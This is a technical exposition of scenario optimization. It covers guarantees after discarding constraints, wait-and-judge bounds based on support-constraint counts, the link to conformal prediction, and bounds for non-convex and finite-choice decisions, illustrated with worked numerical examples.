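Discarding scenarios lets the user add data without making the solution more cautious than they want. Campi and Garatti show this with a one-variable problem of the same form as the oil supplier's. Suppose demand is uniform between 0 and 1 and the supplier accepts a 20% chance of running out, so the best stock is 0.8. With 15 draws and none dropped, the violation probability exceeds 20% in only 3.5% of samples, but it averages 1/16, or about 6%, so the supplier usually buys far too much. With 552 draws and the largest 93 dropped, the chance of exceeding 20% is still 3.5%, but the average violation probability is 94/553, or 17%, so the stock is usually close to the 0.8 the supplier would choose if it knew the distribution.

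### Choosing k after seeing the widths

The theorem holds for a number k fixed in advance. A user who computes ten bands and then picks the most attractive one needs a guarantee that covers all ten, which can be obtained by adding the failure probabilities. If the guarantee for the i-th value of k fails with probability at most β_i, then all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − (β₁ + β₂ + …). Each row in the table of bands has β = 10⁻¹⁰, so the ten guarantees hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. The user can then compare widths with violation levels and choose any row.

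Setting each β_i to 10⁻¹¹ keeps the total at 10⁻¹⁰ and raises the guaranteed level for the narrowest band by only about 0.2 percentage points. But the user has to list the values of k before looking at the results. Someone who tries every k from 0 to 90 and reports only the best must add up 91 values of β.

### Greedy and optimal removal

The rule for choosing which constraints to drop affects how much the objective value improves, but not the violation guarantee. Calafiore compares three such rules. The greedy rule solves the problem, tries removing each support constraint in turn, and keeps the removal that lowers the objective value most. Removing any other constraint would not lower it, so each drop usually takes about d trials. For the cubic band with k = 90, the greedy rule solves roughly 450 problems.

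A cheaper method uses Lagrange multipliers, which most solvers return along with the solution. The multiplier of a constraint measures how fast the optimal cost would fall if one relaxed the constraint slightly. Dropping the constraint with the largest multiplier each time takes only k + 1 solves, or 91 for the band. But a multiplier describes a small relaxation, and removing the constraint completely may have a quite different effect. (A user can also keep all the constraints and pay a penalty for breaking them, which needs a different analysis.)

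Neither method is sure to find the best k constraints to remove. The greedy method can miss a pair of points whose removal together would narrow the band a great deal, because removing either one alone narrows it little. Trying every set of 90 points out of 2,000 would mean solving about 10^158 problems. Much faster algorithms exist, with running time that grows in proportion to N k^d, but they are practical only when d is small.

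For optimal removal, Campi and Garatti can also say something about the cost. Let J(ε) be the lowest cost that the true chance-constrained program allows at violation level ε, which nobody can normally compute. Choose a margin ν between 0 and ε. For suitable N and k, with probability at least 1 − β, the solution after optimal removal satisfies both

V(x̂) ≤ ε and cost ≤ J(ε − ν).

The bound on V(x̂) is the theorem already stated. For the objective value, consider the true optimal decision at level ε − ν. A random scenario violates it with probability at most ε − ν, so it violates about (ε − ν)N of the sampled constraints or fewer. If k is somewhat larger than that, the decision very probably violates at most k of them. Optimal removal could have dropped those constraints, so its solution has an objective value at least as low. The total failure probability is at most the chance that the decision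 violates more than k sampled constraints plus the theorem's bound on the probability that V(x̂) exceeds ε.

A solution with V(x̂) ≤ ε is feasible for the true program at level ε, so its objective value is at least J(ε). The value therefore lies between J(ε) and J(ε − ν). In the one-variable example with 552 draws and 93 dropped, the stock lies between 0.80 and 0.85 with probability 86.5%.

Closer approximation with high confidence takes a lot of data. Calafiore has a similar theorem and calculates that a five-variable problem needs 8,133 scenarios, with 595 of them removed optimally, to put the cost between the true optima for 10% and 6% violation with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. Campi and Garatti acknowledge that the theorem is mainly of theoretical interest. Optimal removal amounts to solving the chance-constrained program with observed frequencies in place of probabilities, which is also nonconvex.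 Dropping points greedily keeps the guarantee on violation but does not guarantee how close the cost is to the true optimum.

### Rules that avoid the factor

The interval example shows why a removal rule that minimizes the objective might really need a weaker guarantee. If the points are uniform between 0 and 1, an interval's violation probability is 1 minus its length. The shortest candidate interval therefore has the highest violation probability, so optimal removal is the worst rule that the theorem has to cover.

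A rule that does not search for the best candidate can give a tighter bound. *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds* (Cannon, 2017) picks a candidate at random. Listing all the candidates would be impractical, so the method solves the problem with a random subset of the scenarios and counts how many of the full sample the solution violates. If the count is k, the solution is a random choice among the candidates that violate k scenarios, and the binomial sum applies without the factor. The user cannot set k directly, so getting a count in the desired range may require repeating the procedure with new subsets. The choice of subset also does nothing to lower the objective value.

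Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020), in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, still remove constraints to lower the cost, but restrict how they may be removed. For the interval, they drop the smallest and largest points together, then the smallest and largest of those left, and so on. This leaves only one possible interval for each even k. With uniform points, they calculate that the probability of V(x̂) > ε is exactly the binomial sum up to k + 1 (that is, k + d − 1 with d = 2).

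Their general method is a cascade of optimization problems:

1. Solve the problem with all N scenarios.
2. Remove the d support constraints of the solution and solve again with those that remain.
3. Repeat until k scenarios are gone, where k is a multiple of d.

The final solution satisfies

Prob{V(x̂) > ε} ≤ the sum, from i = 0 to k + d − 1, of C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i).

The factor disappears because the cascade determines which scenarios are removed. Running the cascade on only the k scenarios it removed and the d that support the final solution gives the same solution at every stage. With probability one, no other group of k + d scenarios accounts for the whole sample in this way. The grouping argument for the narrowest strip then works with k + d in place of d. Any new scenario that violates the final solution would have changed the group if it had been in the sample. So V(x̂) is at most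 the probability of such a change, which follows the binomial law exactly. Romao and colleagues take this step from the theory of compression, which also applies to some nonconvex problems.

The method still requires the problem to have exactly one solution whichever scenarios remain. The support constraints alone must also determine the solution at each stage, which rules out, for instance, drawing the same scenario repeatedly. If a stage has fewer than d support constraints, the cascade fills the batch with other scenarios, in an order fixed by arbitrary labels. These extra removals may not lower the cost, and the final solution can depend on the labels.

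In one respect the assumptions are weaker than those of Campi and Garatti, because the bound remains valid even if the final solution satisfies some of the dropped constraints. The bound is exact if the problem is fully supported and every solution that the later scenarios could produce violates the constraints of all the scenarios removed along the way. The one-variable problem and the interval both have this property, so improving the bound for this cascade requires more information about the problem.

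For the cubic band, the cascade removes 90 points in 18 batches of five, so it solves 19 problems instead of roughly 450. With β = 10⁻¹⁰, the guaranteed level falls from 9.7% to about 8.4%. A user who accepts 9.7% could instead drop 110 points. Neither calculation gives the width of the band. The cascade may need more removals to reach the same width, because each batch discards all five support points, whereas the greedy method removes one point at a time, choosing whichever helps most.

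Romao and colleagues test the trade-off on a manufacturer that makes one product at ten sites from shared resources. The amount of each resource needed per unit is uncertain, and the aim is to produce as much as possible without running out. They draw 2,000 scenarios, set β = 10⁻⁶, and compare the results of removing as many scenarios as each bound permits at violation levels between 1% and 8%. At 8%, the new bound gives about 4% more output because it permits more removals. At 3% and below, there is no gain. The bound would allow 18 removals at 3%, but scenarios are removed in batches of ten, so only ten can be dropped. The cascade is also much faster than the greedy method, taking 11 optimizations to drop 100 scenarios compared with 1,101. Romao and colleagues caution that the comparison with greedy removal depends on the problem.

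### A conformal threshold is a discarding problem

Conformal prediction usually starts with a fitted model. Suppose the cubic curve is fixed and we have 999 new points that were not used to fit it. Each new point has a score R_i, its vertical distance from the curve. To find a threshold that the next score will exceed at most 5% of the time, the standard method is to sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.95 × (999 + 1) = 950.

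O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, write this recipe as a scenario program with one variable. Drop the k largest scores, and then

minimize t subject to R_i ≤ t for each of the remaining N − k scores.

The solution is the largest remaining score. With N = 999 and k = 49, it is the 950th smallest, which is the conformal threshold. Since d = 1, removing one score at a time is the same as removing batches of d, and the factor C(k, k) is 1. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the bound holds with equality.

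The average violation of the threshold is (k + 1)/(N + 1), or 50/1,000, which is the promised 5%. O'Sullivan and colleagues derive this from a more general result that the batch method's average violation is at most (k + d)/(N + 1). For the cubic band with 90 points dropped in batches, that limit is 95/2,001, or 4.7%, close to the 4.5% of points dropped.

But the conformal 5% is an average over all the sets of 999 points the user might have drawn. For a particular set, the probability that the violation exceeds ε is the binomial sum up to i = k, which is about 0.48 for k = 49 and ε = 5%. Almost half of users who follow the recipe therefore get a threshold that new scores exceed more than 5% of the time, though the rate is seldom much above 5%. Someone who wants 99.9% confidence that the violation is at most 5% can drop only 29 scores instead of 49.

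Conformal prediction also has a version of this stricter guarantee, and O'Sullivan and colleagues compare the two. A common formula raises the target from 1 − ε to 1 − ε + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) before choosing the position. For 999 points, ε = 5% and β = 0.001, the raised target is 1.009, and the formula gives no threshold because the target exceeds 1. The binomial sum still gives a threshold in this case because it uses the exact distribution.

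Again, the analyst must fix the number of scores to drop before seeing the scores. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that Lin and Bansal broke this rule in an earlier attempt to connect the two methods, because they determined k only after observing all the samples. One could repair such an analysis by listing the possible values of k beforehand and dividing β among them, as with the ten bands.

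## A sphere around 1,000 points in 100 dimensions: judging the violation after solving

The bounds in the previous sections depend on d, which the user knows before drawing any scenarios. Problems with many variables often have far fewer support constraints than d, and the user can count them after solving. Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, showed how to turn that count into a guarantee. In their example, someone draws 1,000 points in 100-dimensional space from an unknown distribution and looks for the smallest sphere that contains them all:

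minimize r subject to ‖p_i − q‖ ≤ r for i = 1, …, 1,000.

The centre q has 100 coordinates and the radius r is one more variable, so d = 101. For β = 10⁻⁶, the 2008 theorem guarantees only that a new point falls outside the sphere with probability at most 15.17%.

When Campi and Garatti solved the problem, they found 28 points on the surface of the sphere, and these were the only support constraints. With 28 support constraints, their new theorem gives a bound of 6.71% on the violation probability. They had generated the points from a normal distribution, so they could also calculate the true probability, which was 3.67%.

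They then repeated the experiment 500 times. The number of support points ranged from 20 to 43, and the violation probability was below the bound every time, averaging 44% of the bound. Some gap is unavoidable because two samples with the same number of support points can have different violation probabilities, and the bound may fail for at most one sample in a million.

### Why 28 cannot simply replace 101

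Replacing d with 28 in the 2008 formula gives 5.97%, but the formula is not valid when used this way. The simplest counterexample is the earlier problem where one scenario in a million requires x ≥ 1,000,000. The solution is almost always x = 0, with no support constraints. Setting d = 0 leaves the binomial sum with no terms, which would mean that the violation probability is certainly zero, when it is actually one in a million.

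The 2008 formula is exact when every sample has the same number of support constraints. In a problem with 101 variables, that number can vary between samples, and the bad solutions may come from the samples with few support constraints. Campi and Garatti conclude that a simple solution to a complex problem deserves less trust than a solution to a simple problem.

The invalid figure is still useful because no valid bound can be lower. Adding 73 variables that have no effect to a fully supported problem with 28 variables gives a problem with 101 variables that always has exactly 28 support constraints. The 2008 formula with d = 28 is exact for this problem. A bound that covers every problem with 101 variables must cover this one, so it cannot be below 5.97% when the count is 28. Not knowing the count in advance therefore raises the bound by at most 0.74 percentage points.

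### From the count to the bound

For each possible number k of support constraints, from 0 to d, the equation

(β/(N + 1)) × the sum, from m = k to N, of C(m,k) t^(m−k) = C(N,k) t^(N−k)

has exactly one solution t between 0 and 1. Let ε(k) = 1 − t. If s is the number of support constraints in the sample that the user actually drew, then

Prob{V(x̂) > ε(s)} ≤ β.

For small β, the equation is almost the same as

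(N + 1) ε × C(N,k) ε^k (1 − ε)^(N−k) = β,

which again describes a coin that lands heads with probability ε. At ε = 6.71%, the chance of exactly 28 heads in 1,000 tosses is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying by 1,001 × 0.0671 gives 10⁻⁶.

Counting the support constraints after solving raises the bound only slightly, because it has the same effect as lowering β, and the bound rises slowly as β falls. In a problem that always has 28 support constraints, lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁸ would produce the same increase, from 5.97% to 6.71%.

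For the sphere, the new bound is lower than 15.17% with up to about 90 support points. With all 101, it would be about 16.3%. No theorem can improve on the 2008 bound for every count, because that bound is exact for fully supported problems. Campi and Garatti left open whether some other function of the count could be lower for some counts and never higher.

The proof extends the argument for the narrowest strip. Suppose we draw only k scenarios, and let F_k(v) be the probability that all k are support constraints and the violation is at most v. Grouping the samples of N scenarios by which ones are the support constraints gives

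Prob{V(x̂) > ε(s)} = the sum over k of C(N,k) ∫ (1 − v)^(N−k) dF_k(v), with v running from ε(k) to 1.

Every sample has some number of support constraints, so the corresponding probabilities add up to 1 for any sample size m:

the sum over k of C(m,k) ∫₀¹ (1 − v)^(m−k) dF_k(v) = 1 for m = 0, 1, 2, …

For the strip, the moment equation determined the only unknown function, F. Here there are up to d + 1 unknown functions that the equations do not determine, so Campi and Garatti look for the largest failure probability the equations allow.

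This is a linear optimization problem, so duality gives an upper bound on its value. Each equation is multiplied by a weight, and the weighted equations are added together. If the left-hand side of the total is at least as large as the failure probability for every choice of the F_k, the sum of the weights is an upper bound on that probability. Weights of β/(N + 1) for m = 0 to N add up to β, and ε(k) is the lowest level at which this inequality holds for k support constraints.

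### A lower bound as well

The count also limits the violation probability from below. Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, call the number of support constraints the complexity of the solution, since it is the number of scenarios needed to rebuild it. They study how complexity and violation vary together. For each k, they solve

C(N,k) t^(N−k) − (β/2N) × the sum, from i = k to N − 1, of C(i,k) t^(i−k) − (β/6N) × the sum, from i = N + 1 to 4N, of C(i,k) t^(i−k) = 0.

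This equation has exactly two solutions with t ≥ 0. The smaller, t₁, gives the upper bound 1 − t₁, and the larger, t₂, gives the lower bound 1 − t₂, or zero if t₂ is greater than 1. With probability at least 1 − β, the violation probability lies between the bounds for the observed complexity.

For the sphere with 28 support points and β = 10⁻⁶, the interval runs from about 0.8% to 6.8%. The upper end is slightly higher than 6.71% because β must now cover failures on both sides. As N grows, the interval narrows around k/N. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) cites explicit formulas in which the margin around k/N shrinks at least as fast as √(ln N)/√N for every k.

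Garatti and Campi tested the theorem on 1,000 points in 400 dimensions. The problem is to minimize x₁ + … + x₄₀₀ so that no point exceeds x in any coordinate. Each x_j is then the largest j-th coordinate in the sample, and a point supports the solution if it has the largest value in at least one coordinate. They generated each point by drawing 400 independent normal numbers and adding one random shift to all 400. In one experiment, the shift was uniform between 0 and 5. In the other, it was zero 99% of the time and otherwise normal with standard deviation 2. A point with a large shift can have the largest value in many coordinates, so there can be far fewer than 400 support constraints.

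Garatti and Campi ran each experiment 100,000 times. The distribution of violation probabilities had a different shape in each experiment, and neither matched the distribution for a fully supported problem, which has a mean of about 40%. But when they plotted violation against complexity, the results of both experiments were concentrated in the region the theorem predicts. They repeated the second experiment with 2,000 and then 4,000 points, and the violation at a given complexity became lower and less variable. Once the complexity is known, further knowledge about the problem could only reduce the remaining spread.

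### What the confidence does not cover

The theorem's confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶ applies to the whole procedure of drawing a sample, counting the support constraints and stating the matching bound. A user who finds 28 support points therefore cannot conclude from the theorem that, given this count, the violation is at most 6.71% with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶. In *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* (2023), Garatti and Campi proved that no useful claim conditional on the observed count can follow from the data alone.

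The proof is an example in the plane. Each scenario requires x to lie on or above a curve, and the aim is to find the lowest such point. With probability 90%, the curve is a V with its tip somewhere on a horizontal segment. Otherwise it is a U, and all the U-shaped constraints are lower than the V-shaped ones. If a sample contains two or more Vs, two of them support the solution. With 20 scenarios, there can be a single support constraint only if at least 19 of the curves are Us, which has a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸. In that case the solution violates practically every V-shaped constraint outside the sample, so its violation probability is at least 90%. Making the Vs more common brings this lower bound as close to 100% as one likes.

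The example is consistent with the wait-and-judge theorem because such samples almost never occur. The theorem limits the probability that a given number of support points and an excessive violation occur together. Dividing this limit by the probability of that number of support points limits the conditional probability of an excessive violation. If one sample in 20 has 28 support points, at most 2 in 100,000 of those samples have a violation above 6.71%. But a user with a single sample does not know how common its number of support points is.

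Garatti and Campi supply the missing information as a prior, meaning a probability distribution that expresses what the user believed before seeing the data. It only has to cover p_h, the probability that a sample has h support constraints. A prior over all possible distributions of the scenarios would be far harder to specify. Let b(ε) be the largest probability, over all the distributions the user considers possible, that a sample has h support constraints and a violation above ε. Then

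Prob{V(x̂) ≤ ε, given h support constraints} ≥ 1 − E[min(p_h, b(ε))] / E[p_h],

where E denotes the average under the prior. Once ε is a little above h/N, b(ε) falls rapidly towards zero, and the right-hand side is then close to 1 for most priors.

In the example with the Vs and Us, suppose the user believes that either 10% or all of the curves are Us, and gives the second possibility a prior probability of one in ten million. The user then draws 20 scenarios and finds a single support constraint. This would be so improbable if 10% of the curves were Us that the user should now be almost certain that all of them are. The resulting bound is nearly the same as if the user had been certain of this from the start. A user who had ruled out the possibility that all the curves are Us would get no guarantee for any level below about 90%.

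A uniform prior, which treats all possible numbers of support constraints as equally likely, can weaken the guarantee when there are many variables. With 2,500 scenarios, 10 variables and 10 support constraints, the probability that the violation is at most 1% is at least 99.77%. With 1,000 variables and still 10 support constraints, the guaranteed probability drops to 6%, because the prior assigns each number of support constraints a much smaller probability. Raising the violation level from 1% to 1.5% increases the guaranteed probability to 99.86%.

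Garatti and Campi also tried the method on real data: 68,040 images, each described by 25 numerical features. They fitted the most compact box around 500 of the images, a problem with 50 variables, and found 13 support constraints. Given that count and a uniform prior, the box very likely misses less than 7% of images. They repeated the fit on 10,000 random selections of 500 images and measured how many of the other images each box missed. Among the selections with 13 support constraints, the results agreed with the bound.

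They suggest basing the prior on experience with similar problems, or treating all counts as equally likely if there is none. They do not try to settle when such a prior is justified.

### Counting the support constraints

A constraint can be a support constraint only if it is active, meaning that the solution lies on its boundary. The user can therefore remove the active constraints one at a time, solve again after each removal, and count how many removals change the solution. For the sphere, this means 28 further optimizations.

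The count is meaningful only if the problem is non-degenerate, meaning that with probability one, the support constraints alone give the same solution as the full sample. Suppose the oil supplier's highest demand appears twice in the sample. Removing either scenario leaves the stock unchanged because the other remains, so the supplier counts no support constraints, even though removing both would lower the stock. Convex problems are rarely degenerate when the scenarios have a continuous distribution.

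The non-degeneracy assumption concerns every sample the user might have drawn and can be hard to check, so Garatti and Campi also prove a result that relies on the sample actually drawn. The probability that all the active constraints are support constraints and the violation still exceeds the upper bound is at most β. A later theorem, which also covers nonconvex problems, gives an upper bound without assuming non-degeneracy. This bound uses the smallest number of scenarios that give the same solution as the full sample.

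The Scen-Opt tool automates the counting for linear, quadratic and semidefinite programs. Wooding and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Select the scenarios whose constraints have nonzero Lagrange multipliers.
2. Solve the problem with only those scenarios and check that the optimal value is the same.
3. Try removing them one at a time, and leave out any that turn out to be unnecessary.

If step 3 removes an active constraint, the problem is degenerate and the tool displays a warning. The user should then rely only on the upper bound. Removing scenarios one at a time may leave more than the minimum number, which loosens the upper bound but doesn't invalidate it. Wooding and colleagues note that the tool cannot detect degeneracy in samples that were never drawn, so the user must judge whether the lower bound applies.

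### Paying for violations

Discarding scenarios was one way to make a solution less cautious. Another is to let the solution break constraints at a price:

minimize c(x) + ρ(ξ₁ + … + ξ_N) subject to f(x, δ_i) ≤ ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

Here ξ_i measures how much the solution violates constraint i, and ρ is the penalty per unit of violation. A very large ρ recovers the ordinary scenario program. Lowering ρ never increases the original objective value c(x̂), but it usually increases the number of violated constraints. The problem remains convex, unlike the problem of choosing the best k scenarios to discard.

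Garatti and Campi prove that the same equation and the same two bounds apply when k is the number of scenarios that the solution violates plus the number whose constraints are active. The solution must be unique, and for any fixed decision x, a new scenario must have zero probability of putting x exactly on the boundary. The fraction of sampled constraints that the solution violates would be too optimistic an estimate by itself, because the optimization pushes the solution up against the constraints. Adding the active constraints, at most d of them, corrects for this.

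Their example is a manufacturer with 50 workplaces and two limited resources, whose consumption per unit of output is uncertain. They draw 2,000 scenarios and set β = 10⁻⁶. With every constraint enforced, the solution has four support constraints, and the probability of running short is between 0 and 1.4%. They then allow shortfalls but penalize the square of the larger one, and solve the problem with 22 different penalty weights. At the weight they choose, 46 scenarios are violated or active, output is 50% higher than before, and the probability of running short is between 0.9% and 4.7%. All 22 intervals hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − 22β, so the manufacturer may compare the results before choosing a weight.

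If the manufacturer discarded 40 of the 2,000 scenarios, the 2011 theorem would guarantee only that the violation probability is at most about 12%, at the same β. That theorem has to allow for all 50 variables and the worst possible removal rule. With a penalty on violations, the optimization determines which constraints the solution breaks, and the bound depends on the number of scenarios that affect the solution. But the user cannot set the number of violations directly and has to find a suitable ρ by trial.

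### Properties that the design did not use

After solving, a user may want to know how often the solution has a property that the optimization did not consider. Carè and colleagues obtain a guarantee from the scenarios already used for the design, which avoids testing the solution on fresh scenarios that may be hard to obtain.

One of their examples is a controller for the sideways motion of an aircraft with seven uncertain parameters. The cost combines deviations from steady flight with control effort. They draw 2,000 versions of the aircraft and find a controller whose cost is at most 12.04 for all of them. Four scenarios determine the solution, so with β = 10⁻⁷, at most 1.53% of new aircraft violate the design constraint that ensures this cost bound.

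They then ask how often the cost would exceed 9.63, which is 20% lower. A stricter version of the design constraint ensures the lower cost, and 71 of the 2,000 scenarios fail it. Adding the four scenarios that determine the design gives at most 75, for which the upper bound on the probability of exceeding 9.63 is 6.94%.

To justify this calculation, Carè and colleagues add the number of scenarios that fail the stricter test to the decision. A new scenario that fails this test then changes the enlarged decision even if the controller stays the same, while one that passes both tests leaves it unchanged. The existing theory requires only this behaviour and that the decision not depend on the order of the scenarios. The four scenarios that determine the controller and the 71 that fail the test are enough to rebuild the enlarged decision, so its complexity is at most 75.

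The method is also useful when the property the user wants is too hard to optimize directly. In a second example, a controller has to return an inverted pendulum to its upright position quickly and without much oscillation. Whether it does so depends on the roots of a polynomial, which are complicated functions of the controller's settings. Carè and colleagues instead solve a linear program that brings the polynomial's coefficients close to target values, and then check the roots in each of 2,000 scenarios. The probability that a new pendulum fails the requirement is between about 5% and 14%. Accepting a settling time about 75% longer lowers the upper bound to 2.17%.

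Repeating the check for many cost levels gives upper and lower limits on the whole distribution of costs. With 100 levels and β = 10⁻⁷ for each, all the limits hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵. A user can then compare a cautious decision with one that is usually better but occasionally much worse.

### Several requirements at once

Some decisions have to satisfy several parties, each with its own requirement and data. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026) considers m requirements with a separate set of scenarios for each, all drawn independently. Removing one scenario at a time gives a count of support scenarios for each requirement. The aim is to estimate how often a new scenario will break at least one requirement.

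A simple approach is to bound the violation probability of each requirement separately and add the bounds. The sum allows for every violation probability being at its upper limit at once, which is extremely unlikely. Garatti and colleagues extend the moment equations to all the requirements together, which excludes most such combinations. They compare the two approaches for β = 10⁻⁷.

| Requirements | Scenarios for each | Support scenarios for each | Sum of separate bounds | Collective bound |
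|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 4 | 21.6% | 5.4% |
| 25 | 2,000 | 2 | 35.6% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 1 | 90.7% | 5.4% |

With 60 requirements, each with 1,500 scenarios and one support scenario, the separate bounds add up to more than 100%, which gives no guarantee. The collective bound is 7.3%.

These figures come from one choice of weights in the duality argument, for which the bound has a nearly explicit formula. Other weights give differently shaped regions for the m violation probabilities, and some suit a user who cares more about particular requirements than about the total. Garatti and colleagues computed such regions by brute force for two requirements, and say that finding an efficient method for more than two is an open problem. Their theorem also assumes non-degeneracy, though they expect later work can remove this condition.

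## Choosing from a finite list and other non-convex problems

Convexity does not apply to many decisions, such as picking one of M suppliers, because a company cannot move gradually from one supplier to another. Suppose the company draws N scenarios, each a test that a supplier either passes or fails, and picks a supplier that passes all N.

A supplier whose violation probability is above ε passes one test with probability less than 1 − ε, and all N with probability less than (1 − ε)^N. At most M suppliers are this bad. The probability that at least one of them passes every test is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities, so

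Prob{some option passes all N scenarios and has V > ε} ≤ M(1 − ε)^N.

The right-hand side is at most β exactly when N ≥ ln(M/β) / −ln(1 − ε). With M = 10⁶ options, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, this bound is 27.63 / 0.01005, so 2,750 scenarios are enough.

Checking a single supplier chosen in advance would take 1,375 scenarios, and choosing from a million suppliers only doubles that number. Each extra scenario multiplies a bad option's chance of passing them all by at most 0.99, so 69 extra scenarios halve that chance and offset a doubling of the list. The number of scenarios needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Going from a million options to a billion adds 687 scenarios.

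The bound covers every option that passes, so the company may choose among them by any rule. Missing the cheapest one costs money but does not weaken the guarantee. If no option passes every test, the company can accept options that fail at most m tests. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues prove in *Randomized methods for design of uncertain systems* (2015) that the bound is then M times the binomial sum up to i = m.

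They try the method on a problem like the regression bands, using a list of 400 candidate bands made from polynomials of 20 degrees with 20 widths each. At ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶, they need 1,981 scenarios to choose from the list. They use another 1,981 to construct the candidates, because the list must not depend on the scenarios used to test it. By their formula, a convex program for a polynomial of degree 15 has 32 variables and needs 7,090 scenarios. The convex program's band is about 2% narrower on average, but its degree has to be fixed beforehand, and they took that degree from the list method's result.

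### One variable and ten support constraints

A small example shows why the bound for convex problems cannot be reused without changes. A laboratory wants to reserve the same hour every day on a shared machine, as early as possible. Each day another user takes the machine for one of the first ten hours, chosen at random, and the eleventh hour is always free. The laboratory has records of 50 days and reserves the earliest hour that the other user never took in that period.

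The laboratory reserves an hour with a 10% violation probability whenever the records miss at least one of the first ten hours, which happens in 5.1% of samples. Under the list bound with M = 11, the violation probability exceeds 9.9% in at most 6.0% of samples. The one-variable formula would put this limit at 0.901⁵⁰, or 0.5%, but it does not apply here, even though the decision is a single number.

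The convex theorem fails here because a scenario rules out one hour but leaves the hours on both sides available. If the records include all of the first ten hours, the laboratory reserves the eleventh. It takes ten scenarios to determine that choice, because without a record of hour 4, for example, the laboratory would reserve hour 4. In a convex problem with one variable, a single scenario is always enough. A longer working day would raise the number needed, and *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives a counterexample in which it has no upper limit.

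*Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) argues that the proofs for convex problems use convexity only to limit the number of support constraints. Any other limit on that number would then work, as long as the problem is non-degenerate. But non-convex problems are usually degenerate, as Garatti and Campi (2024) point out in *Non-convex scenario optimization*. If the records show hour 4 on six different days, none of those days is a support constraint, because removing one leaves the other five. The same happens when the oil supplier's highest demand appears twice. Two quite different scenarios can also have this effect if both rule out the same attractive decision.

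### Support lists

A support list is a group of sampled scenarios that produces the same decision as the full sample, but would produce a different one if any scenario were removed from the group. For the laboratory, it consists of one record for each hour earlier than the one reserved. There may be many support lists, and the complexity of the decision is the length of the shortest.

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, turn the length of a list into a guarantee. The user first chooses a violation level ε(k) for each possible length k, with ε(N) = 1 and

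the sum, from k = 0 to N − 1, of C(N,k) (1 − ε(k))^(N−k) = β.

If the decision satisfies all N sampled constraints and the user finds a list of length s, then

Prob{V(x̂) > ε(s)} ≤ β.

Dividing β equally among the N terms gives an explicit formula:

ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N × C(N,k)))^(1/(N−k)).

The proof repeats the supplier argument, with groups of scenarios in place of suppliers. There are about 166 million ways to choose three scenarios out of 1,000. Each group of three leads to one decision, and the other 997 scenarios are independent of it, so they serve as tests. If the decision's violation probability is above ε(3), it passes all 997 with probability less than (1 − ε(3))^997. Adding these probabilities over groups of every size gives β.

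The theorem allows almost any way of making the decision, including a solver that stops before it reaches the optimum. The same scenarios must always lead to the same decision, and the decision must satisfy all of them. The list can be longer than necessary, but extra scenarios raise the bound.

Campi and colleagues apply the theorem to a control problem in which eight successive inputs, each a whole number from −5 to 5, should bring an uncertain system close to a target state. They draw 1,000 versions of the system and minimize the largest final deviation, which is 0.0257. Three of these scenarios are enough to reproduce the solution, so with β = 10⁻⁶, the deviation exceeds 0.0257 for at most 3.9% of new systems. An earlier theorem for problems with whole-number variables guarantees in advance only that 511 scenarios are enough, which is too many to give a useful bound with 1,000 scenarios.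 In 100 repetitions, three to seven scenarios were enough, and the violation probability never exceeded the bound.

In this example, the simpler list bound does slightly better. There are 11⁸ possible input sequences, about 214 million. For any one of them, finding the largest deviation in the sample is a one-variable problem like the oil supplier's, so the violation probability exceeds ε with probability at most (1 − ε)^1,000. Summing this over all the sequences gives a bound of 3.2%, which the user knows before drawing any data.

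Garatti and Campi's 2024 theorem improves on both figures. They prove that nearly the same equation as for the sphere in 100 dimensions gives a valid upper bound for non-convex problems, with the length of the shortest support list in place of the number of support constraints. A list of three then gives about 2.5%. The theorem asks more of the decision rule:

- The order of the scenarios must not matter.
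- Adding scenarios that the decision already satisfies must leave it unchanged.
- Adding a scenario that the decision violates must change it.

An exact optimizer with a fixed rule for breaking ties meets all three conditions. A solver that stops at a local optimum may not, in which case its user has to use the earlier theorem instead.

Some of the convex results do not carry over to non-convex problems. Without non-degeneracy there is no lower bound on the violation probability, and the binomial sum can fail as a bound even when the length of the list never varies. Campi and colleagues give an example in which each scenario is a random tangent to a circle. Among the points where two tangents cross and that lie on the circle's side of every other tangent, the rule selects the one farthest from the centre. Two scenarios always determine the decision, yet with ten scenarios the chance that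 the violation probability exceeds ε is greater than the binomial sum for d = 2. This rule does not meet the requirements, because a new tangent that the decision satisfies can still change the decision by creating a crossing point farther out.

### Compression and Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension

In learning theory, a method that can rebuild its result from a small part of the data is called a compression scheme. If k of the N scenarios are enough to rebuild a decision, the other N − k serve as a test of it. The test is slightly biased because the user chose which k scenarios to set aside after looking at all the data. The factor C(N,k) corrects for this, and it has little effect when k is small because it also enters only through its logarithm.

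In *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, Campi and Garatti (2023) study the probability that the compression changes when one new example is added to the compressed set. Under suitable conditions, such as those met by the cascade that removes constraints in batches, this probability is an upper bound on the violation probability.

Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, use this quantity to find how fast the bounds tighten with more data. Let k be the size of the compressed set plus the number of other sampled examples on which the decision fails. For any fixed confidence, the violation probability is at most k/N plus a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The previous margin was larger by a factor of order √(ln N). The 1/√N rate is also the best possible for estimating the probability of a fixed event from its observed frequency, so one can estimate a decision's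 risk at the same rate even when the same data are used to construct it.

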